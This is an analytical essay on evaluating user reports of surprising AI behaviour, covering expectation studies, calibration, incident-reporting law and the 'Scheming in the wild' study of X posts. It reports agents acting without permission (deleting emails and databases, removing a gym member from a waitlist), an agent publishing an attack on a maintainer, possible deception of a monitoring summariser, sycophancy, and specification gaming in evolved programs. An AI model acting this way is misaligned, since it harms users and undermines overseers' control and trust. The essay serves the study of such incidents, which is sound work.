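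The study covers only questions with a right answer. Respondents judged unnamed models and did not have to predict whether a model would flatter them, ask permission or spend their money. Later researchers have studied what users expect of named products and what they expect during real conversations.

### Expectations against performance

In July 2026, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues tested what happens when users are misinformed about a model before they use it (*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*). They recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave each of them one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Before starting, each participant saw a page that introduced the model. A third of the pages described the model accurately, a third oversold it, for instance by presenting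 GPT-3.5 as GPT-5, and a third undersold it.

Participants then used the model for three tasks: recreating a target image, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny acronyms. Before and after the session, they gave the model one rating for usefulness and ease of use and another for intelligence. After each task, they reported whether the model had fallen short of, met or exceeded their expectations.

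The introductions changed what participants expected. Before using the model, the oversold group rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7 on average, while the undersold group rated it 4.79. The gap narrowed with use but did not close. The quality of the finished work depended on which model participants actually used, and the introduction had no significant effect on it.

Morabito and colleagues then looked at what predicted the change in each person's ratings. In the table, the coefficient β is how many standard deviations the rating change rises when the predictor rises by one standard deviation.

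| Predictor | β for usefulness and ease of use | β for intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Change in the user's confidence at the task | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |

Neither coefficient for quality differs significantly from zero. If we take these results at face value, people changed their minds about a model based on how it compared with their expectations, and hardly at all based on the quality of what they produced with it.

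This part of the study is weaker than the experiment. Participants rated whether the model had met their expectations only after each task, so the rating may partly reflect how much they liked it. GPT-5 graded the finished work, and its grades correlated at only about 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. Grades this noisy could hide a modest effect of quality, though they were good enough to detect that better models produced better work. The researchers also tested each predictor separately, so the table doesn't show how much expectations would matter after controlling for confidence.

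The random assignment makes the effect of the introductions more convincing. The effect implies that a company can disappoint more users by overselling a model that hasn't changed. Frequent chatbot users were no less affected by the introductions than others, which casts some doubt on the view that regular users know what a product should do and will notice when it goes wrong. But everyone used the model for a single session, and people might learn more from using the same product for months.

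### Words that mislead and expectations that arrive late

Some expectations come from ordinary language. Someone who asks for an "enthusiastic" article expects it to be energetic, not dishonest. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) looked for words that models interpret differently from how people do. They calculated how adding a word to a prompt shifts a model's output, and used this to find pairs of words with similar effects. They asked three annotators about each pair, for example whether asking for an enthusiastic text should also make it more dishonest, and counted an effect as unexpected only if all three agreed.

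The method found mismatches in small models from 2024. When the researchers asked Meta's Llama 3 8B to be "enthusiastic", its output was more dishonest than the plain version 97% of the time. When they asked it to edit text to be "humorous", the result was more demeaning every time. Current models may not share these faults.

Here the annotators gave their expectations without seeing any output, and they agreed with each other, so one user's odd idea of the product can't explain the mismatch. Any sensible specification would also rule out dishonesty. Yet a user might never report it, because she sees only the enthusiastic article, with no plain version for comparison.

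In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 4.8 million real conversations for follow-up messages that showed what the user had wanted from the previous answer. From these they built ExpectBench, a test with 12,000 interactions and 34,876 expectations. Many of the expectations were that an answer would be practical or follow instructions.

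Li and colleagues tested six models on user expectations that an earlier answer had failed to meet, which makes the test hard. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 2.72 out of 5 for meeting these expectations. When models had to predict from the first message alone what the user would want, the best covered only about 40% of the expectations, even with ten guesses. All six models were old or small by the standards of 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about current products. Li and colleagues also left out simple acknowledgements such as "wow, thanks", which excluded welcome surprises.

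Li and colleagues call a failure to meet these expectations misalignment, but users may not have had many of them when they wrote their first message. Someone who asks for help planning a weekend in Lisbon, sees the suggested hotels and replies "cheaper, please" may have had no budget in mind until she saw the prices. Her reply is stronger evidence of what she wants now than of what she expected when she first asked.

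### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. People also misremember their own predictions as closer to the outcome than they were. Someone who gave a candidate a 40% chance of winning an election may recall, after the victory, having said 60%.

This can distort surprise reports in both directions. A user whose agent deletes a folder may be astonished, but decide a week later that she always knew the agent was careless and describe the event as typical, so her surprise goes unrecorded. Another user may report a firm expectation that he never had, much as people reconstruct their intentions in Großmann's account.

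Hindsight can bias reviewers too. A reviewer who starts with the lost folder and reads backwards through the log will find the warning signs obvious, and may blame the model for missing something that nobody could have spotted at the time. One precaution is to give a second reviewer the log only up to just before the deletion and ask what the model should do next.

### Asking for predictions before the output

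A developer or researcher can avoid much of this by collecting predictions in advance. The procedure below takes this idea from Vafa and colleagues and applies it to what a model does, as well as to whether its answers are right.

1. Choose prompts from ordinary use as well as from surprise reports. With complaints alone, every user would look badly informed.
2. Ask the user to describe in their own words what the model will do with each prompt. Only then show them a list of possible outcomes, such as "it asks before deleting anything", because the list may put ideas into their head.
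3. For each outcome, ask how likely it is, from 0 to 100%. Ask separately whether the model ought to do it, so that predictive and prescriptive expectations don't get mixed up.
4. Record which model and settings the user believes they have, how often they use it, and what they have read about it.
5. Save the answers, then run the model several times on each prompt, since its behaviour can vary. Have someone who hasn't seen the predictions mark which outcomes occurred.
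6. Show the user one of the outputs, picked at random, and ask whether it surprised them and whether they welcomed it.
7. A week later, ask what they had predicted. The difference from the saved answers measures their hindsight bias.

A user who reports a surprise has already seen the output, so it is too late to ask them to predict it. A reviewer can instead give the same prompt and settings, without the output, to twenty similar users and ask what they expect the model to do. If eighteen predict what it did, the person who complained had an unusual expectation. If none do, the behaviour would surprise most people, though it may still be correct.

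The procedure misses many expectations because nobody would think to mention them. A user who asks for a meeting summary does not consciously predict that the assistant won't email it to a client, so the open question in step 2 won't catch that expectation, and researchers are unlikely to put it on the list. Prediction exercises work best for behaviour that a developer already suspects might be a problem, such as acting without permission.

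### Scoring one user's calibration

A person is well calibrated if the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Suppose a user makes 20 predictions about an office assistant that can send emails and edit files. In ten of them, she gives a 90% chance that the assistant will ask before taking a particular action. The other ten are about the length and format of its replies.

| Her predictions | Stated chance | Number | Came true | Share that came true |
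|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will ask before acting | 90% | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| It will use a table | 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| It will reply in one sentence | 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% |

She is well calibrated about format but expects the assistant to ask permission much more often than it does. Ten predictions is a small number, but if each had an independent 90% chance of coming true, six or fewer would come true only about 1.3% of the time.

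The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't) across all 20 predictions. A perfect score is 0. The predictions about asking add 6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9² = 3.30 to the sum of squared differences, the ones about tables add 3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6² = 1.20, and the ones about short replies add 1 × 0.8² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.80. The total is 5.30, so her score is 5.30 ÷ 20 = 0.265.

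Someone who answered "50%" to everything would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better. She did worse because she was overconfident about permission. If she had said 60% for those ten predictions, her score would have been 0.22.

The assistant acted without asking four times, and these are the cases she would be most likely to report. At a stated chance of 10%, each has a surprisal of 3.3 bits. A reviewer could not conclude from her four complaints alone that the assistant was out of control, or from her score alone that she was a poor judge of it. Calibration compares her predictions with what the assistant did, so a misaligned assistant would make even a well-informed user look badly calibrated.

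The reviewer therefore has to check each case against the standard. Suppose that in three of the four, the user had switched on automatic approval a month earlier and forgotten about it. Those surprises came from a miscalibrated expectation, and she may need a clearer reminder of her settings. In the fourth, automatic approval was off and the assistant emailed a client without asking. Her 90% was too low in that case, because the assistant should have asked every time.

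## Collecting reports and checking that they are authentic

Scoring a user's calibration requires her saved predictions and the assistant's log. For most surprises nobody saved a prediction, and a reviewer outside the company usually can't see the log. That reviewer has to rely on what people chose to report, which varies with where they report it.

Pressing the thumbs-down button under an answer can let the developer see the whole conversation, but users often don't give a reason. Users who post a screenshot usually do, but they choose how much of the conversation to show.

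### Where reports come from

| Channel | Who reports | What it tends to miss | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback inside the product | Users | Users who just close the window | Immediate |
| Staff reports | Employees of the developer | Most of what happens to customers | Depends on the company |
| Public posts | Users with an account and a reason to post | Confidential work, dull failures | Minutes to days |
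| Incident databases | Editors and programs that read the news | Failures that no journalist covers | Days to months |
| Mandatory reports to authorities | Mainly developers | Anything below the legal threshold | Usually days |

Developers see far more of their models' unexpected behaviour than anyone else. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of such behaviour. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, notes that the framework OpenAI published that month came with six episodes. The two figures aren't comparable, since many of the episodes under examination presumably come from training and testing. But a developer that publishes voluntarily chooses which cases outsiders see.

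Staff can report behaviour that customers would not encounter, such as that of a model used only within the company. California now requires large developers to maintain an anonymous internal channel for such reports (National Law Review). According to CalMatters (2025), the state's whistleblower protections cover employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a support worker who reads hundreds of complaints about the same odd behaviour might not qualify.

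Incident databases mostly depend on the news. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, added 148 entries between May and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The OECD's monitor listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards by mid-September. It collects news articles automatically and uses AI to explain how it labels them.

That method is better at counting news stories than failures. In March 2026 the OECD's monitor filed a study of nearly 700 misbehaving chatbots and agents as one "AI incident", under the heading *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*. It listed 15 articles about the same study, but its program labelled 14 of them as incidents (harm had occurred) and one as a hazard (harm could occur).

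### Reporting duties in California and the European Union

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovering an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists four kinds of incident:

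- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls, in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

An analysis by the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

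None of these triggers involves surprise. The fourth comes closest to misalignment, but the wording quoted by the law firm Goodwin (2025) limits it to deception against the developer's "controls or monitoring." A model that deceives a customer about having saved her files would not meet that definition. Members of the public can also report to the state, as the law firm O'Melveny notes, but the same definition applies to their reports. The state will start publishing anonymous annual totals in 2027, according to McGuireWoods (2025).

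One of the European Union's two reporting duties is in Article 73 of its AI Act, which requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) introduced draft guidance on this duty. As OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* summarises it, an incident is serious, whether or not it surprised anyone, if it involves death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment.

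The EU has since delayed much of its high-risk regime. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amended law, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The reporting duty in Article 73 is in a different chapter. But the delayed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, so the duty arguably has little to apply to before December 2027.

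Article 55 is more important for chatbots. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The amendment left this duty in place, and since 27 July 2026 the AI Office has also been able to investigate and fine these providers.

Unlike the drug regulators' rule for urgent reports, the Californian and European rules depend only on whether an incident is serious, not on whether it is new. A developer therefore has the same deadline for reporting a harm described in its system card as for one that nobody foresaw. Developers don't have to report a harmless but baffling behaviour, even though it might be the first sign of a new problem.

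### "Scheming in the wild", stage by stage

Public posts can fill some of this gap. The most detailed attempt to use them is *Scheming in the wild*, by Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. With funding from the UK's AI Security Institute, they searched X for evidence of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which includes misalignment without concealment and concealment without misalignment.

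| Stage | Posts or incidents left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected, October 2025 to March 2026 | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that scored 5 or more out of 9 | 895 | 0.5% |
| Unique incidents | 698 | 78% |

To be collected, a post had to mention AI, include an image or a link to a shared chat, and contain a word about scheming or a reaction word. The scheming words included "lie", "delete" and "without asking". The reaction words included "omg", "wtf" and "can't believe", along with emoji for shock and fear. The researchers expected the reaction words to produce many false positives.

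The reaction list consists mostly of terms that suggest alarm, such as "skynet", "overlords" and "tyranny". It doesn't include "surprised" or "unexpected". A calm message such as "Huh, I didn't expect Claude to do that" would not have matched it.

A cheap, fast model then screened the posts by rating each one's relevance, with instructions to rate doubtful posts higher. The "medium" rating was for behaviour that "seems unexpected or concerning" but came with little evidence. The researchers describe the posts that passed in the words of the "high" rating, so this step apparently removed posts that reported a surprise and little else.

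Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read the remaining posts, including the text in their images, and scored the strength of the evidence from 0 to 9. The researchers told it to choose the lower score when unsure and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. They also told it to ignore the user's tone and "score the behaviour, not the reaction." A score of 5 meant that a transcript or screenshot gave clear evidence and that ordinary explanations were less plausible than misalignment or concealment.

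**Merging duplicates.** Finally, the researchers grouped posts about the same event. Of the 895 posts, 112 were about a single user whose agent deleted or archived hundreds of her emails while she told it to stop.

Overall, the researchers found about one credible report for every 3,800 posts they collected. This ratio doesn't measure how often a surprised user has found misalignment, because the search also caught jokes, advertisements and general arguments about AI, and the paper gives no separate yield for the reaction words. Someone could measure that yield by scoring a random sample of posts that matched only a reaction word and comparing it with posts that matched only a scheming word.

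The 698 incidents also vary in quality. Most of them (516) scored exactly 5, which under the scoring guide means partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. A minimum score of 6 would have left 182. Only 30 scored 7 or more, the level meant to convince a sceptical expert.

Some of the 698 incidents are duplicates. The software had grouped five posts about Replit, a coding tool, as one incident, and a later review split them into five. But according to the paper's descriptions, two of these posts concern the same deleted database, two concern the same wiped codebase, and one is a round-up of several tools' failures. The database deletion also appears to be the one Fortune reported in July 2025, three months before the study period began.

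The paper calls this review "manual", but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool used. The review covered only groups of three or more posts, so smaller groups may contain errors too. Some of those errors would lower the count, because the grouping software could also merge separate events. For example, it had combined six users' complaints about Claude deleting their data, and the review correctly separated them.

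### How far to trust the scores

To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts and the researchers compared the results with those of nine models. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

Each disagreement counts as the square of the gap between the two scores, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

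The agreement score between the two experts was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 had an agreement score of 0.77 with their consensus, the highest of the nine models. It was also the most consistent when it scored the same posts three times.

The model's agreement with the consensus does not show that it judges these posts better than a person does. The consensus was usually the average of two experts' scores, which removes some of the noise in each, so it is easier to agree with than either expert alone. The researchers also used the same 52 posts to choose the best of nine models, which inflates that model's score.

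A larger problem is that the researchers picked the 52 posts to include examples of every behaviour they were looking for. In the real data, only one screened post in 200 scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly gave such a score to one screened post in 500, it would produce about 370 false reports, or two-fifths of the 895. A test on 52 posts would probably contain no such error. Checking a random sample of the 895 by hand would give a much better estimate of how many are false.

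Even perfect agreement between the model and the experts would show only that they judge posts the same way, since both had to rely on what the user had posted.

### Why the number of incidents rose

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the first and last months of their data, each 32 days long.

| | 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 9 February to 12 March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
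| Posts that passed screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

The rise in incidents is far too large to be chance. But models may have behaved worse, people may have used agents more, or users may have become more likely to post good evidence. These factors multiply:

reported incidents = agent tasks × share that go wrong × share of those that users post with evidence.

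Suppose people gave agents three times as many tasks and became 1.3 times as likely to post a screenshot when something went wrong. The number of reported incidents would then be 3.9 times as high, even if the models behaved the same as before. For it to be 4.9 times as high, the share of tasks that went wrong would have to rise by only about a quarter.

Greater attention probably explains part of the rise in incidents. The story about the deleted emails went viral during the last month, and a famous case can prompt other people to post their own. Merging duplicates removes copies of the famous story but leaves these separate reports in the count. A worse public mood can't account for the whole rise, because general complaints about AI grew much less than incidents did.

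Heavier use of agents seems likely to matter more. OpenClaw, the open-source agent behind the deleted emails, appeared in November 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models for agents in February. Agents can also do more that is worth reporting, such as deleting a user's files, which a chatbot without access to them can't do. The researchers leave the question open because only developers know how many tasks went well.

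The centre has continued counting through its Loss of Control Observatory. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the centre gave its July figures to The Guardian in August 2026 and called on AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents. IT之家's Chinese news report *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives the exact numbers as 158 incidents in June, 306 in July, and 1,664 so far in 2026.

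Reported incidents nearly doubled from June to July, but June was a quiet month. If the annual total runs from January to July, July was only about 28% above the January to May average of 240 incidents a month. July's rate of 9.9 incidents a day is also almost the same as the 10.0 a day in the last month covered by *Scheming in the wild*. Unless the observatory changed how it counts, reported incidents were no more frequent in July than in early March.

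The observatory still picks up far more incidents than news coverage does. It recorded over three times as many in June and July as the AI Incident Database added in three months, although the two use different definitions. In one of the observatory's cases, which Eastern Eye describes, an Australian gym member's agent removed another member from the waiting list for a popular class to get its user a place, apparently without the user's knowledge. Few newspapers would have covered this incident on its own.

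### Checking whether a report is authentic

Screenshots are easy to fake, since anyone can edit the text of a web page in their browser before taking one. Shaffer Shane and colleagues therefore prefer links to shared chats, which users can't alter. They also gave lower scores to jokes, promotions and implausible claims, but a model given only an image can't reliably detect a careful forgery. One of their most striking examples seems to show Claude trying to deceive a second model that summarises its reasoning for users, though they acknowledge that they can't verify it.

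False alarms of this kind spread in late January 2026 from Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post messages to each other. Screenshots seemed to show agents planning to communicate where humans couldn't read them. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, looked into three of the most widely shared. He traced two to accounts whose human owners were promoting messaging apps for AI, and found that the third showed a post that didn't exist. Many people were sincerely alarmed by these screenshots, so a reader's surprise is weak evidence that the behaviour took place.

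A genuine screenshot can still mislead by leaving things out, so a reviewer should ask for the conversation from its first message, the user's settings, and any standing instructions. A shared link may not include all of these.

The only incident to score 8 shows how much this extra material helps. An agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting program, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. The maintainer wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later published its instructions, which contained no request for anything like this. The owner could have edited them before publishing, but evidence from two people with different interests is much stronger than one user's screenshot.

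Role-play is a common reason context matters. A chatbot asked to play a computer that wants to escape may produce alarming lines twenty messages later, and a cropped screenshot will hide the user's request. The researchers excluded extended role-play about sentience, but could do so only where the post revealed it. In another of their examples, Google's Gemini privately reasoned about how to manipulate the user's impression of it, but the user appears to have asked it for a mocking tone.

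People also post the results of experiments as if they had happened in ordinary use. Researchers often build artificial situations to test whether a model will misbehave. The results can be important, but they don't show what customers encounter. Shaffer Shane and colleagues excluded the experiments they detected from their count, though they call this sorting imperfect. Experiments are often easy to recognize from a full log, for example because the "company database" contains only invented customers.

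In several of the published incidents, part of the evidence is what the model said when the user confronted it. One agent "admitted" that it had recommended a design because that would keep it in control. Such confessions need particular care, since a model may agree with an accusation only because the user made it. The paper warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour, and the same caution should apply to confessions. A record that the agent changed a file is better evidence than its later explanation of why it did so.

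Reviewers often try to reproduce the behaviour by running the same prompt again. If it recurs, that is useful evidence that the report is authentic. A failed attempt doesn't prove the report is fake, because a real fault may not recur when tested, as happened with the Turkish Airlines altimeter. A genuine report may also turn out to describe a fault in the product rather than in the model.

### Who reports, and when

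Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data with Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients report suspected reactions to medicines. Regulators can't confirm all of those reports either, but they still find them valuable. Drug safety researchers also have decades of evidence on how reporting goes wrong.

Most adverse drug reactions are never reported to a regulator. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies that had compared reports with an independent count of reactions. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%. In studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, it was still 85%.

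No comparable figure exists for language models, because nobody outside the developers has an independent count. Some users and failures are probably under-reported more than others. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that programmers often can't share their employer's transcripts, and that less technical users may not recognise what they have seen. X also attracts many people who work in technology, so its posts will over-represent coding agents and under-represent other uses, such as a patient asking a chatbot about her medicine. Some failures go unreported because they leave users nothing to notice.

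Reports can also surge when nothing harmful has changed. In 2007, a drug company changed the tablets that most thyroid patients in New Zealand took. The new tablets looked and tasted different but contained the same active ingredient. Newspapers and television then covered patients' complaints. Faasse, Cundy and Petrie (2009), in *Thyroxine*, report that New Zealand had received 14 reports of adverse reactions to the drug in the previous 30 years. It received more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the change, a monthly rate about 2,000 times as high.

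An update that changes a chatbot's tone could have much the same effect. Users can see the difference, and once the press reports that the model has become worse, they have a reason to blame the update for every bad answer. Their complaints may be sincere, and some may be right, but the number of them would be a poor measure of how much the model had changed.

A reviewer can partly correct for publicity by recording when the behaviour occurred, when the user reported it, and whether the user had already heard of similar cases. Reports made before the first news story are especially valuable because the story can't have inspired them. Without this information, even a large rise in reports is hard to interpret. The number of reports nearly doubled between June and July. If the share of incidents that users report rose from 6% to 12%, reports would double even if the number of incidents stayed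 the same.

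## Checking whether the surprising behaviour was correct

An authentic report can still describe a model behaving correctly. The model may have given a true but unexpected answer, or been right to contradict or refuse the user. It may also have behaved as its developer intended, in a way that nobody had explained to the user.

A reviewer can check some of these cases in a minute, while others may take years to settle, so it helps to estimate early how long a check would take.

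### Unexpected answers that are true

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had found a counterexample using the company's model Claude Fable 5. The problem dates from 1884. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* recounts that many people, including two famous mathematicians, had claimed to prove it. All their proofs contained subtle errors.

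The conjecture is about polynomial functions that move points around in space. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a function stretches or squeezes the space around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the function never folds or crushes space near any point. According to the conjecture, another polynomial function can then always send every point back to where it started.

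Alpöge's function takes a point (x, y, z) to a new point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Two facts make it a counterexample. The determinant is −2 everywhere, which Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, calls a tedious but simple exercise in calculus. The function also sends different points to the same place. If we put in (0, 0, −1/4), nearly every term vanishes and we get (−1/4, 0, 0). If we put in (1, −3/2, 13/2), then 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and the coordinates are

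- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

No function can send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to two different places, so nothing can undo Alpöge's function.

The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls this "an extremely quick verification". Finding the function was much harder. For the determinant to be constant, up to 1,329 coefficients must cancel, but a polynomial of this kind has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so Tao thinks nobody was likely to find the function by brute force. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed both facts with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), an entry dated the same day as the announcement. Their result covers three or more dimensions and leaves the two-dimensional conjecture open.

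Nobody had to trust Claude or Alpöge to accept the result, however surprising it was. If Claude had instead produced a long proof that the conjecture was true, mathematicians would have had to check every step, and judging by the problem's history, they could easily have missed a mistake.

Move 37 was much harder to check. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On its 37th move in the second game, it placed a stone where hardly any professional would have. Google estimated from its data that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the move, a surprisal of about 13 bits. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that the commentators first thought the move was a mistake.

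Nobody watching could show by calculation that the move was good, so they had to wait to see how the game went. AlphaGo won, and Hassabis writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right position. But winning is weak evidence that any single move was good, since a player can make a mistake and still win.

Stronger Go programs have since made the move easier to judge. In the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37?*, the main developer of KataGo, one of these programs, explains that modern programs rate the position about the same before and after the move, and that AlphaGo had other options that were about equally good. A recent version of KataGo gives the move a probability of about 25% before searching ahead, or a surprisal of only 2 bits. Commentators were therefore wrong when they first saw the move as a blunder, and later popular accounts apparently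 overstated its importance by treating it as the turning point.

Most surprises from a chatbot fall between these two cases. A user surprised by a spreadsheet total can add up the column again, but if a chatbot advises her to turn down a job, she may never find out whether the advice was good. When an answer is easy to check, a reviewer should check it, however implausible it seems. When checking is difficult, the reviewer can still assess whether the model used the information it had and was honest about its uncertainty, but should record the answer as unresolved. A better tool may make it possible to check the answer later, as happened with move 37.

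### Real solutions and exploited loopholes

A result can also pass its check and still be worthless if the check was flawed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who "evolve" programs. In this method, a computer makes many randomly altered copies of a program, scores them, and creates the next generation from the highest scorers. The results often surprise the researchers who wrote the software.

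In 1997, one of these researchers, Feldt, tried to evolve software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software controls the braking pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary program, so he suspected the simulator. When a force was too large for the simulator to store, the number rolled over to zero. The evolved software was braking with enormous force, which the simulator sometimes recorded as no force. The software earned a perfect score because it seemed to put no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

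Another researcher, Babak Hodjat, set his system the multiplexer problem, in which a program must learn which input signal to pass on. The system evolved solutions that seemed to have too few rules to work. Hodjat's team suspected a scoring bug and tested a solution on every possible case, but it got all of them right. When they examined the code, they found that the solution needed fewer rules because it exploited the order in which the software evaluated them.

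Both teams were surprised by a result that looked too good to be true and suspected a fault. They had to look more closely to tell that Feldt's team had one and Hodjat's did not.

These cases suggest testing separately whether a surprising success is right and whether the system reached it by permitted means. The first test must use what people wanted, which may differ from the score. Feldt wanted aircraft to stop safely, so his software failed this test despite its perfect score.

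A result can pass the first test and still be reached in the wrong way. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which simulated animals had to learn which items were food and which were poison. Some chose correctly while ignoring almost everything they could sense. The researchers had always presented food and poison alternately, so the animals only had to alternate between eating and not eating. This stopped working once the researchers randomised the order. But nobody had forbidden it, so the fault lay in the experiment. Experimenters, like people who write behaviour specifications, have to set the permitted means in advance, or any unexpected method can look like cheating afterwards.

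An AI agent can get the right result by unacceptable means, such as answering an exam question correctly after secretly reading the answer key. Similarly, if Claude had broken into someone's computer to find Alpöge's function, the Jacobian conjecture would still be false, but Anthropic would have a serious problem. An agent that follows every instruction and still books the wrong flight has probably made an ordinary error. A reviewer can often judge the result from the output alone, but judging the means usually requires the log.

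### When the model contradicts or refuses the user

Users often build false assumptions into their questions. A model that points this out may surprise them, but it is behaving correctly. OpenAI updated its Model Spec in August 2026 to clarify the guidance on "false or unsupported premises", according to its release notes.

Users don't necessarily reward this behaviour. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, two to be agreeable to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. The researchers tested how well each version kept to the truth when a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer. They also had 200 people each talk with one version about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week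 should become standard.

| | Told to put accuracy first | No special instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after pressure from a simulated user | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Correct answers on a different test, without pressure | 53.0% | 54.3% |
| Participants' satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.76 | 4.41 |
| Participants' trust, out of 5 | 3.73 | 4.26 |

Participants also rated the accurate version as less respectful (3.66 out of 5) than the most agreeable version (4.47), which was correct only 8.7% of the time under pressure.

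The policy questions had no correct answer, and Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in a separate test, so the result doesn't mean that people knowingly preferred wrong answers. Their instructions changed the model's tone as well as how much it agreed, so participants may have disliked how it disagreed more than the disagreement itself. Still, if a model can lose this much approval by following an instruction to be accurate and respectful, a complaint that it was "rude" or "argumentative" is poor evidence that it was wrong.

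Users may not notice softer corrections. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models on requests that contained a false statement, such as a student's request for study materials about it. The answers averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three pushed back. The researchers then asked 300 people to rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's answer. After reading an answer that pushed back only indirectly, English and German speakers rated the statement as inaccurate about 29% of the time. When the answer said outright that the statement was wrong, this rose only to 47% for English speakers and 44% for German speakers. Among Chinese speakers, only answers that mixed indirect pushback with affirmation significantly corrected beliefs.

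A user who misses a correction may later complain that the model confirmed something false. The reviewer should read the whole answer before accepting the complaint. If the correction is there but buried on line 30, the answer was truthful but still served the user badly.

Models also contradict users who are right. Shortly after Alpöge's announcement, Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the Jacobian conjecture before the counterexample was found. Claude replied that the premise wasn't quite right because no counterexample existed, though it did ask him for a source. Presumably its training data ended before the announcement, so it had reason to be sceptical but not to be so definite.

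Sheahan describes a similar mistake by ChatGPT. A user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was, and ChatGPT, relying on out-of-date sources, confidently described a different earthquake. The user questioned this several times, but ChatGPT stood by its answer each time and said there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the area. In both cases the user knew about something more recent than the model's information, so reviewers should be especially careful with contradictions about recent events.

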